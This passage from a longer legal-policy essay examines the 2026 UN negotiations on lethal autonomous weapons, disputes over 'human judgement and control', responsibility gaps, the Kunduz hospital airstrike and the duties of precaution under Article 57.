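The terms in the American phrase all describe a person's state of mind or conduct, not power over the weapon. A commander would satisfy the phrase by studying the target area carefully, honestly concluding that an attack is lawful, and launching a munition that nobody can recall. If the rule also required control, an inspector would check what limits the commander had set on the munition and whether anyone could have stopped it.

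There is a reasonable case for the American wording. The law of armed conflict judges attackers' decisions by the information they had at the time, and it has never required a gunner to be able to stop a shell in flight. A rule requiring human control could also forbid a weapon that would have killed fewer civilians than the alternative. Several delegations argued in March that human control was not part of existing law and did not belong in the text.

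But a shell is in the air for a minute or two, while a loitering munition may search for hours after the commander has made the judgement. Pakistan replied that states should ask whether the safeguards meet the challenges of this century, and should not reject words merely because older treaties lack them. The ICRC wanted the text to restate existing rules, clarify how they apply to autonomous weapons, and add specific measures. According to Varella, many delegations rejected the American phrase as insufficient to protect civilians or uphold the law. Stop Killer Robots had argued that week, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), that accountability is only possible with meaningful human control.

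Varella links the American refusal to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over AI in autonomous weapons. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. The agreement's reported wording bars the company's system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The clause restricts very little if no law or policy requires human control, and the American directive refers to judgement instead. A binding rule from Geneva that used the words "human control" would have given the clause a law to refer to.

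Belgium warned the meeting against a "consensus spree", in which delegates delete one paragraph after another until nobody objects to what is left. Delegates did roughly that at the group's next session.

### The September 2026 elements

The group held the last session of its three-year mandate from 31 August to 4 September. Robert in den Bosch circulated a revised draft on Thursday morning. He moved discussion of the paragraphs on the human role to an informal session that evening, according to a transcript of the day's meeting (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The group adopted its report by consensus on Friday night.

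The June draft required "human judgement and control". The September text keeps the word "control" but puts it first, referring to "control and human judgement". Hankyoreh 21 counts the word order among the week's most bitterly disputed points. "Human" naturally describes both nouns in the June version but only "judgement" in the later one. Portugal and Pakistan were among those who wanted to keep the June order, arguing that "control" could otherwise mean control by a machine alone.

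The fear has some basis, because a guidance computer does control a missile's fins. A lawyer could answer that the element is about complying with the law of armed conflict, whose duties fall on people, so control by a machine alone would not serve its purpose. When In den Bosch presented the report a week later, he described the element as a requirement meant to ensure compliance with that law, accompanied by practical measures and an explanation of how control and judgement are exercised. The United States avoided an explicit commitment to human control, while its opponents kept a requirement that goes beyond judgement and care.

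The definition of the weapons changed as well. Paragraph 25 of the report covers weapons and other components that together can identify a target, select it and engage it without an operator stepping in. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", but the final one only requires them to be "operating together". Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) illustrates the difference with a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was outside the old wording. Sari thinks that under the new wording, sensors and analysis software might count as parts of an autonomous weapon, and need a legal review, merely because they can feed data to it. In den Bosch told delegates that the new words meant the same as the old ones.

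If Sari is right, the text could apply to far more people than the one who launches the munition. The staff who run a shared sensor network would be working on a component of an autonomous weapon, perhaps without knowing which weapon will use their data.

The paragraph excludes weapons directed at a "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, In den Bosch said this means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If people choose only a category and the system picks objects within it, the system is still an autonomous weapon. This reading is close to the American directive's rule on groups and would presumably have the same problem when a formation scatters.

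### What the group deleted

Hankyoreh 21 compared the published report with the June draft and found that these provisions had gone:

- a requirement that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how the weapon operates
- a ban on using the weapon when its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires
- a ban on making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully
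- a bar on material changes to targets or mission parameters without a person's action or approval
- a fresh review when changes affect how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets
- a limit on the number of engagements the weapon can carry out by itself

Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear. The next day, a representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions. One defined traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Türkiye said that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. Italy defended traceability and explainability, saying they help the people responsible for a weapon find bias in it and prevent unintended attacks.

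The adopted text drops the four terms but keeps part of the idea. In den Bosch's summary of it mentions a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. A commander could meet that requirement with a good briefing on how the weapon behaves. The requirement probably wouldn't oblige anyone to keep the logs that investigators need after a bad strike, the loss that Moon Ah-young of the South Korean peace group Peacemomo pointed to.

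Israel wanted to cut the reference to anticipating the weapon's effects. It said the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm using the information available before an attack, but does not make foreseeing the weapon's own effects a condition of lawful use. The United States considered the clause redundant because another provision already required lawful use. Austria was baffled because the clause had been in the draft for a long time, no delegation had questioned it, and in Austria's view it fully reflected existing law. If the United States is right, removing the clause changes no one's obligations. However, the removal takes out a sentence that an officer without legal training could have applied to a particular weapon.

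In den Bosch explained one of the deletions. Some delegations could not accept "shall" in the paragraph on manufacture because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. He removed the whole paragraph and left the subject to future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted this but did not block the text.

Hankyoreh 21's finding on mission parameters needs qualifying, because a weaker provision on them may have survived. A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye said it understood one of the sub-paragraphs as not ruling out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had already authorised.

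An earlier draft, from December 2025, would also have allowed these weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, but that restriction was gone by July. The ICRC asked the group to restore it and to add a ban on weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. It warned that police forces might come to use weapons designed to target people, and that armed groups could acquire and modify them. It still called the July draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty and urged states to preserve it, but most of the deletions came later.

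### What Türkiye put on record

Türkiye joined the consensus, but its statement shows how little a government could believe it had conceded. It denied that "control and human judgement" created a new standard or required constant direct control, and said that the word "must" in the text reflects only obligations each state already has. It did not want the text treated as evidence of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument, and rejected any reading that would oblige states to share source code or training data.

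One government's statement makes it harder to claim later that all 128 members accepted control and human judgement as a legal duty, though it doesn't determine what the text means for the others. During the final week, France reminded colleagues that they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty and were compiling elements for a possible instrument.

The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called the result an important step, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria said at the preparatory meeting for the review conference that the outcome was "quite below our expectations", and complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but considered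 it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Supporters of a treaty had a practical reason to accept a thin text, because rejecting it would have left them with no agreed text.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group recommended that the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November, endorse the elements and decide by consensus what the group should do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the conference, includes in its count governments that were only open to negotiating such a treaty.

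The UN talks broke down without agreement on a treaty mandate just before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections, according to the Guardian's account as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The legal news site Jurist attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including Russia and the United States. The two accounts are compatible, since the United States had favoured voluntary norms during the conference and Russia was the country still objecting on the last night.

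The conference gave the group a two-year mandate, for 2027 and 2028, "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The mandate is a small advance on the 2023 one, which covered only elements of an instrument. But "elaborate" is weaker than "negotiate", and "instrument" can mean a non-binding political declaration.

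Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward". Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, thought the talks had produced little agreement. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the decision as diluted.

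The United States considers existing law adequate and thinks any new text should describe it accurately. In September its delegate asked the group to state legal principles correctly and to mark clearly which parts of the text were not law. This matters to the United States because it expects lawyers to cite the text against it. Russia also considers existing law sufficient, sees no convincing case for extra restrictions, and argues that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm done in war. Unlike the United States, Russia readily uses the phrase "human control", which commits it to little because it wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control.

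European governments are divided over how fast to move. Austria, Belgium and Ireland belonged to the bloc that wanted a treaty within a year. Switzerland favours a two-tier approach, with a ban on some autonomous weapons and rules for the others. It told the group in September that the draft was already the minimum. The United Kingdom asked for a new mandate with broad support within the CCW and did not call for a treaty when it spoke at the preparatory meeting.

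The ICRC and the campaigners want binding rules because they think general duties written for human soldiers do not specify what an army should do with a machine that selects targets. During the conference, the ICRC returned to the older phrase in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), calling on states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". It had supported "human judgement and control" in the drafts, so it evidently considers the two phrases compatible.

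The disagreement over procedure may matter more than the one over vocabulary. Consensus keeps the countries that build most of these weapons in the talks, but it also gives each of them a veto. A treaty without them might restrain only armies that had no such weapons. Campaigners can point to the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which willing states negotiated outside the CCW after talks there failed to produce them, but the United States and Russia have joined neither. Russia has already said that taking autonomous weapons to another forum would be counterproductive.

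### Formulas outside Geneva

Some governments have adopted their own wording, mostly in policy documents that bind nobody outside their own forces. In 2022 the British Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. "Involvement" is broader than "control". The ministry said it could mean real-time supervision or control through limits people set on a system beforehand, so a British commander could comply without being able to recall the weapon.

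Australia described a "system of control" in a 2019 paper for the Geneva group, in which control builds up through design, testing, legal review, training, rules of engagement and the orders for a particular operation. This is a realistic account of how armies work, because the person at the console rarely determines much alone. Its weakness is that the people responsible for each stage can rely on those responsible for the others. A tester may assume that the rules of engagement will keep a weapon away from towns, while the officer who writes those rules assumes that the tester has checked how the weapon behaves in towns.

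NATO's 2021 AI strategy is the closest to the American text. It commits allies to developing and using AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", the same words as in the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles. More than 50 governments have endorsed a political declaration on military AI, launched by the United States in 2023, under which states should ensure that their personnel exercise "appropriate care". The idea of care therefore has considerable support outside the United States, although neither document is legally binding.

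China has said it supports a ban, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. Its 2018 position paper for the group listed five features of these weapons: they are lethal, act without any human intervention or control throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon with an off switch would lack the third. Few armies would want a weapon with all five, so such a ban would barely restrict China. A 2022 Chinese paper treats autonomous weapons as acceptable if they remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time. This is stricter than the American directive in one respect, since it would seem to exclude a munition that nobody can recall.

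The United States and China have also discussed human control directly. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written summary of the meeting. The record of the talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 is vaguer. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America (November 2026).

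## Does the duty of care fall on the human or on the machine?

The formulas from Washington, Geneva and Beijing all refer to people, but a rule on autonomous weapons can either require an officer to check the target or require a manufacturer to build a weapon that hits the right one. Most governments hold that only people and states can owe a duty of care. Some engineers would rather judge the weapon by how well it performs compared with a soldier. In practice, armies divide the precautions among the people who design, test, approve and use a weapon, which can make it hard to tell afterwards who was careless.

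### A weapon cannot break the law

The United States has argued since at least 2017 that the rules on attacks bind people and states, and that a weapon can neither obey nor break them. In a paper for the Geneva group that year, the Department of Defense pointed to homing missiles, which armies have used for decades without anyone expecting the missile to work out whether its target is lawful. The United States made the same point in a 2024 submission to the UN, quoting the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, a handbook for military lawyers, which states that the law "does not require weapons to make legal determinations".

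In its 2019 report, the Geneva group accepted that legal obligations fall on "States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not machines". Under one guiding principle, people remain responsible for these weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots, which disagrees with the United States on most issues in these talks, welcomed the same idea in the chair's draft.

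States have legal duties, and so do companies in most legal systems, so a weapon cannot be exempt merely because it is not human. But a missile, unlike a state, has no officials who can change its conduct and no treasury to pay for damage, and punishing one missile would not deter others. If the duty fell on the weapon alone, in practice nobody would bear it, and the person who launched the weapon could blame it for the harm.

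The two sides agree on this premise but draw opposite conclusions from it. American officials conclude that a weapon may select targets without making any legal assessment, as long as the people who use it have made theirs. The ICRC (2026) holds that the law requires humans to make assessments specific to the context, and that autonomous weapons challenge this requirement. If a munition picks its target two hours after launch, perhaps nobody has assessed an attack on that target.

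The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) notes that the rules apply to an "attack", and that firing a weapon once may be only part of one. On this reading, a commander who has judged the whole operation has judged the attack. This is reasonable for an artillery barrage, but the wider the attack, the less the commander's judgement concerns any particular target in it.

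The American position also leaves open how accurate a weapon has to be. Suppose a munition hits a lawful target six times out of ten. A weapon can't break the law, even when it hits a bakery instead. Whether a person has broken the law depends partly on what that person knew about the weapon's failures.

### A machine that errs less than a soldier

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, proposed a standard for the machine itself in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that robots need not be perfect to have a place on the battlefield, only better than human soldiers at following the laws of war. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. A robot would not kill to avenge dead friends. It also has less need to shoot first to save itself, so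 it can wait to see whether a man in a doorway is armed.

In Arkin's design, a separate piece of software called the "ethical governor" checks each proposed action before the robot fires, and blocks any that would violate constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Another component shows operators what they are taking responsibility for when they authorise a mission. So even in this design, people carry the responsibility, and the performance standard determines only whether an army may use the robot.

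American officials argue similarly, without conceding that the law requires any particular score. According to the 2024 submission, AI can combine data from several sensors to identify targets more accurately, and it can let commanders wait longer before they have to strike. The 2017 paper gives the example of a defence that automatically shoots down incoming shells. A commander protected by it has time to consider a response and does not have to fire back immediately at wherever the shells came from.

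Software that is accurate on average can still lead to an attack that kills mostly civilians. Suppose a program recognises every rocket launcher it sees and mistakes one civilian lorry in a hundred for a launcher. In a desert with 50 launchers and 100 lorries, it will flag all the launchers and about one lorry. In a town with 5 launchers and 2,000 lorries, it will flag the 5 launchers and about 20 lorries. The software performs as tested in both places, but an officer who struck everything it flagged in the town would hit about four civilian lorries for every launcher.

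Defenders of the standard can reply that the only problem here is the use of the wrong average. An officer who knows roughly how many lorries the town has can work out the four-in-five figure and refuse to strike on the software's output alone. Human observation doesn't offer certainty either, since a sentry's report of a launcher is only as reliable as such reports usually are at that distance and in that light. The legal test also involves probabilities, because it depends on the harm an attacker expects. Refusing the software also does harm if the alternative is unguided artillery, because the people the artillery kills have as good a claim to protection as the lorry drivers.

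This reply seems right, but it still relies on a person to notice that the town is not like the test range and to decide whether the figures apply there. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction (2025)* takes a similar view, that the relevant question is when commanders must take greater care, not the technology as such.

Soldiers' performance is also hard to measure. Engineers can test a classifier on a million labelled images, but armies seldom put infantrymen through thousands of scored trials, and civilian deaths from real strikes often go uncounted. Proportionality judgements can't be scored against an agreed answer, because competent officers disagree about how many civilian deaths would be justified to destroy a bridge. A faulty software update can affect every munition in a fleet at once, whereas a tired soldier's mistake is usually limited to that soldier.

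### Dividing the duty

In the example of the crane lorry that resembled a rocket launcher, the developer may know that the training images included hardly any cranes. The tester knows that errors doubled in heavy rain. The legal reviewer knows how the army plans to use the weapon, and should notice that nobody has tested it in a town. The commander has heard about a new building site by the market, and the operator can see a man in a hard hat. It would be unfair to expect any one of them to know all of this, but it is fair to ask each of them to act on what they know and pass on what the next person needs.

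The United States government proposed in its *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) that designers, developers, officials who authorise acquisition or deployment, commanders and operators should each answer for their own decisions. American delegates still took this position in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

The 2020 text considerably narrows this responsibility by limiting it to decisions "governed by IHL". A programmer who picks training images in peacetime is mostly not making such a decision. The people who know the weapon's weaknesses best therefore have some of the most limited duties under international law. The 2017 paper suggests that people who do wrong while developing or testing a weapon could be held responsible at least under domestic law.

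Meier and Hill (2018), in *Targeting, the Law of War, and the Uniform Code of Military Justice*, explain 2017 guidance from the US Army's top lawyer. Under this guidance, a targeting duty binds only soldiers with the authority to make the decision concerned. An officer who controls surveillance aircraft has to consider sending one for a second look. A junior soldier may not know what an attack is supposed to achieve, and so can't weigh its value against the harm to civilians. The 2019 American paper adds that all combatants who carry out attacks, whatever their rank, must at least show due regard for reducing the risk to civilians.

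A machine's tested reliability helps determine whether a person is being careful in relying on it. In 2023 the United States and six allies submitted draft articles to the Geneva group that would allow combatants to rely on an autonomous function only in good faith and with due diligence. Whether they were diligent may depend on how well they could expect the function to perform, what customary alternatives they had, and how urgent the situation was.

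On this approach, the error rate matters because somebody ought to know it. A commander who launches a munition without learning anything about its test results has been careless, even if the results were excellent. If the commander studied the results but a contractor had falsified them, the commander probably was not careless, and the contractor should be held responsible.

Dividing the duty works only if information reaches the person who needs it. In 2026 The Cove, a professional forum of the Australian Army, published a scenario in which a commander has ninety seconds to decide on a strike that an ally's software has recommended with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has met none of the analysts behind the recommendation and cannot fully audit the model. According to the article, published Australian doctrine does not yet set out the standard for such a decision. The article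 suggests that the operator read out the recommendation, the score, the model's name and any warning about the origin of its data, and that the commander acknowledge each item. This would at least establish who knew what, but it would take up some of the ninety seconds.

### What a legal review demands of the weapon

A rule can set a requirement for a weapon without making the weapon responsible for meeting it. A building code may require a bridge to carry forty tonnes, but the people who design and build the bridge are responsible for meeting that requirement. Similarly, the draft articles of 2023 provide that autonomous weapons "must not be designed to" target civilians, which is an instruction to designers and to the governments that employ them.

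Legal reviews are the main way of applying such requirements before a weapon reaches the troops. American reviewers mostly ask whether the law forbids the weapon in all circumstances, according to the 2017 paper. For autonomous weapons, much depends on whether the weapon is "inherently indiscriminate", meaning nobody could use it in accordance with distinction and proportionality. The 2019 paper gives the example of a targeting function so erratic that it attacks civilian objects at random. Existing law therefore does set a minimum standard for the machine's performance, but a very low one. A munition that mistakes one lorry in five for a launcher might pass review, since an army could lawfully use it in a desert with no lorries.

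Most of the legal limits therefore come from the rules on how a weapon is used. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (Schmitt, 2013) relied on this distinction between a weapon and its use in replying to Human Rights Watch.

With autonomous weapons, some questions about use do arise earlier, during the review. The 2017 paper accepts that if engineers can program how a weapon will behave in combat, lawyers may need to consider that programming. A lawyer reviewing a rifle has no reason to ask how it will respond to a soldier with raised hands, but this may be the most important question when reviewing a munition that searches for people.

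According to the same paper, the law of war does not as such require rigorous testing, though testing is good practice. This position is a little odd, because a lawyer can hardly determine whether a weapon is indiscriminate without knowing what it hits. Pentagon policy does require rigorous testing. The 2023 directive also makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but it gives no figures for them.

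Reviews could also check what a weapon leaves for people to do. Article 36's *Evaluating human control* (2017) proposed strengthening national reviews as one way to implement a future treaty commitment to human control. A very accurate weapon could presumably still fail such a review if its design gave the operator too little opportunity to control it.

### The responsibility gap

In *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts* (2017), the American analyst asked whether handing targeting decisions to machines would make war more humane, or lead to more accidents and less human responsibility. Both could partly come true, because there might be fewer wrong strikes but nobody to answer for those that still happened.

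In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made the classic argument that autonomous weapons leave a gap in responsibility. He held that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be blamed for wrongful deaths in it. The programmers are hard to blame, because they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes picks wrong targets, and a machine that learns will do things they never foresaw. The commander gave the order, but the more the machine chooses for itself, the less the order determines who dies. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be unethical, and compared them to child soldiers, who also act with some independence but can't bear full responsibility.

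The argument is strongest for a machine with far more independence than today's loitering munitions. A commander who sends a munition with a known tendency to confuse lorries and launchers into a town full of lorries has chosen to run that risk, and it is fair to blame the commander for it. The programmers' warning about this tendency helps to excuse them, but it makes the commander more blameworthy.

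*Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues that serious crimes require a guilty mind, which a robot lacks. Commanders would usually escape liability unless they knew or should have known what the robot would do and could have prevented it. Victims who sued in American courts would face the immunity that protects the armed forces and often their contractors.

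The usual reply is command responsibility, the doctrine that superiors are liable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish. A prosecutor has to show that the superior had effective control over the offenders, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and did not take the necessary and reasonable measures. Because a munition doesn't commit crimes, the doctrine fits the people around an autonomous weapon much better than the weapon itself. If operators repeatedly commit crimes by launching munitions at a market, and their colonel reads the reports and does nothing, the colonel is liable under the doctrine as usual.

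Commanders cannot easily escape responsibility by staying ignorant. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg held in the Hostage Case that generals could not plead ignorance of reports sent to them. Meier and Hill apply the same reasoning to a soldier who neglects a duty to check a no-strike list, which names places that forces must not attack. The reasoning would extend fairly naturally to an officer who never opened a munition's test report.

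Commanders also answer for their own decisions to attack, whether or not a subordinate has committed a crime. For this reason the United States denies that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap. It adds that automatic logs could make investigations easier. That would require armies to keep the logs and show them to investigators, but the Geneva group dropped traceability, among other requirements, in September 2026.

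### Why carelessness is seldom a crime

Meier and Hill, both US Army lawyers writing in a personal capacity, expect prosecutions for negligence in targeting to be "extremely rare". Targeting involves discretion, and the law does not punish a mere error of judgement. Their main precedent is the German general Lothar Rendulic, whose troops levelled whole villages in northern Norway because he wrongly believed that Russian forces were in pursuit. A Nuremberg tribunal found that his decision might have been a mistake but was not a crime. Under the US Army's 2017 guidance, an unintentional error is criminal only if it amounts to plain incompetence or an abuse of discretion, and the person was culpably negligent given how things looked at the time.

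International courts have set different thresholds for war crimes. According to Just Security, the states that founded the International Criminal Court in 1998 required intent and left out recklessness, which is roughly the knowing acceptance of an unjustified risk. For a person who gave an order, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only awareness of a substantial likelihood that someone would commit a crime in carrying it out. Opinio Juris' *The Attack on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz* (2020) opposes recklessness as a test for targeting, partly because everyone involved in an attack knows that the information may be wrong.

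Relying on a machine makes both intent and recklessness harder to prove. An officer who trusts the label "launcher" does not intend to hit a crane lorry. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor has to show that the officer was aware of a serious risk, even though the software's output gave the officer reason to think the risk was small. If a score of 0.94 means that such labels are right 94 per cent of the time, the officer accepted a six per cent chance of error, which few people would call a substantial likelihood. About 30 of 500 such strikes would still hit the wrong target, and a prosecutor who examined each of them separately could find that none was reckless.

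The person who knows about a fault may also not be the person who uses the weapon. A tester may have seen the software mistake cranes for launchers, while the officer who fires the weapon may never have heard of the problem. A criminal case against either usually requires that the same person committed the act and knew about the problem. The case against the officer becomes much easier if the software has already hit two cranes and the officer read the report before using it again.

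### The hospital in Kunduz

People can scatter knowledge and responsibility in this way without AI. On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130U gunship, a large aircraft that circles and fires cannon at the ground, attacked a hospital run by the aid organisation Doctors Without Borders (MSF) in the Afghan city of Kunduz. American investigators counted at least 30 dead. Doctors Without Borders (2016) puts the number at 42, including 14 of its staff.

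The crew was looking for a building about 400 metres away that the Taliban supposedly held. The coordinates from Afghan forces led to an open field, so the crew searched for a match for the verbal description and found the hospital. One crew member, watching through a television sensor, picked out the correct building and wanted to be certain of the compound before anyone declared the people there hostile. After more radio exchanges, the crew went back to the hospital, which also fitted the description.

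U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) records that the crew observed the target and friendly forces for 68 minutes without identifying a hostile act. They saw nine people, some walking and some asleep. The friendly convoy was nine kilometres from its objective and not under threat when the American ground commander approved the strike. The aircraft fired 211 rounds.

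Much of the American command had the information that would have prevented the attack. The hospital had been on the no-strike list for almost a year, and at least 35 people had received its coordinates by email. A headquarters emailed the location to an officer on the aircraft, but the message did not arrive in time and nobody checked whether it had. One minute before the crew opened fire, that officer radioed the target's coordinates to headquarters, where the staff neither acknowledged nor plotted them.

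MSF staff began telephoning American officials about eleven minutes after the shooting started at 2.08 a.m. One operations centre asked the crew about the target but did not order a ceasefire, and the aircraft kept firing for another eight minutes. The strike ended at about 2.38, according to the *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* by CENTCOM, the command then in charge of American operations in the region.

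The investigators found that the ground commander and the aircraft commander each "had a duty to know" that the compound was protected, and had the resources to find out. According to Just Security, their report found breaches of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. CENTCOM (2016) accepted that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but did not call this a war crime, a term it said is "typically reserved for intentional acts".

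The investigation identified sixteen service members, including a general, for possible discipline. Senior commanders removed some from their posts, issued reprimands, and ordered counselling and retraining. *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime; 16 soldiers disciplined* (Eckel, 2016) reported that no one faced a court-martial. The penalties were still real, since a reprimand can stall an officer's career. But MSF complained of a "lack of meaningful accountability" in a statement quoted by Noema.

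Lawyers criticised the reasoning as well as the result. Just Security objected that the report never examined whether the errors amounted to recklessness. Meier and Hill think CENTCOM was wrong to suggest that only intentional acts can be war crimes. They also point out that the investigators did not ask whether anyone on the aircraft, or any commander, had a legal duty to check the no-strike list by hand. Under the 2017 guidance, a person who fails in such a duty through culpable negligence may lose the defence that they did not know what the target was. An order to make a specific check is therefore much easier to enforce than a general call for care.

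If the aircraft had carried software for matching buildings to descriptions, and it had picked the hospital with a score of 0.94, the crew member with doubts might have kept quiet. The commanders would have had a better excuse for the misidentification, but not for attacking people who were doing nothing hostile or for responding slowly to the telephone calls. But software with access to the no-strike list might have blocked the target.

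Afterwards, the American military gave extra training to more than 9,000 personnel and began loading the list onto aircraft systems in advance. The equipment change is probably more dependable than the training during a night operation.

### Paying without proving fault

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. The United States accepts that this includes their use of autonomous weapons. But there must still be a breach of international law. In the American view, set out in the 2017 and 2020 papers, accidents and equipment malfunctions do not violate the law of war merely because they kill civilians. If a munition malfunctions even though everyone took due care, nobody has committed a crime, the state has done no legal wrong, and the victims' families have no claim against anyone under the law of war.

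Victims might still receive money. After the airstrike on the Kunduz hospital, the United States made condolence payments to more than 170 individuals and families and set aside $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. The payments were $3,000 each, according to WGBH's *16 U.S. Service Members Disciplined in Mistaken Airstrikes on Afghan Hospital* (2016). Zabihullah Niazi, a nurse who lost an eye and an arm, received one and called it "insulting".

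The American law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed requiring states to pay compensation. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer must pay. In *War Torts* (2016), Crootof argued that states should be liable for serious violations involving autonomous weapons even if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Her 2022 article with the same main title extends the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks, with or without autonomous weapons.

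Under liability without fault, victims would not have to prove what an officer knew about the software. Governments would also have a financial reason to test their weapons properly, since they would have to pay even when the operator was blameless. If this liability applied only to autonomous weapons, it might encourage armies to return to cruder weapons that kill more people, a problem that the 2022 version avoids. A rich state could still treat the payments as a running cost of war. States would also have to agree to the scheme, which seems unlikely because several have resisted even the words "human control".

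## How much checking does the law expect before someone acts on a machine's output?

Attackers have legal duties before they fire, whether or not anyone could later convict them or make their government pay. Most of these duties are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that also requires legal reviews of weapons. The article does not mention software, but it covers the decision to attack regardless of where the information came from, so it applies to anyone who attacks based on a machine's output.

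### Constant care, verification and cancellation

Under the text published by the United Nations, armed forces must take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects in military operations. People who plan or decide on an attack must also "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and that the law does not specially protect it. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and abandon any attack likely to do excessive harm. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that puts civilians in least danger.

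Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that the duty of constant care has legal force of its own, although people often treat it as a preamble to the other duties because it is so general. The specific duties concern attacks, meaning acts of violence against the enemy, whereas constant care extends to all military operations, including troop movements before any fighting. This wider scope matters for AI because officers make some important decisions before anybody has planned a particular attack, such as how suspicious a person must look before the software flags them. According to CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, an operation that puts civilians at higher risk generally requires more care.

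The duty to verify requires a commander to make an effort, not to be right, so a commander who checks properly and still hits the wrong house has not broken it. Quéguiner holds that bombing on mere suspicion violates the principle of distinction, so firing on a rumour may breach the duty even if the house turns out to be a barracks. In his account, an army need not own the most advanced reconnaissance equipment, but it must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available. When in doubt, it must get more information before attacking. It must also check again if time passes between the decision and the attack, so a target that software flagged on Monday may need to be rechecked before an attack on Thursday.

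The duty to take precautions can also favour using machines. Quéguiner argues that states have no obligation to buy precision weapons, but must use the ones they have where this is practicable and would spare civilians. Most of the legal writing he surveys instead leaves the choice of weapon to the commander. If he is right, an army might break the law by not using software it already has, if that software spots civilians in drone footage better than its analysts do.

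Attackers must call off an attack, or at least pause it, once it is clear that the target is not a military objective, that the law specially protects it, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft were attacking a convoy in Yugoslavia when planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large columns. The planners suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look at the convoy. NATO called off the attacks after reports of civilian vehicles among the military ones. Quéguiner thinks the planners acted properly once they had doubts, but could still be liable for not having doubted the target before the first wave of attacks.

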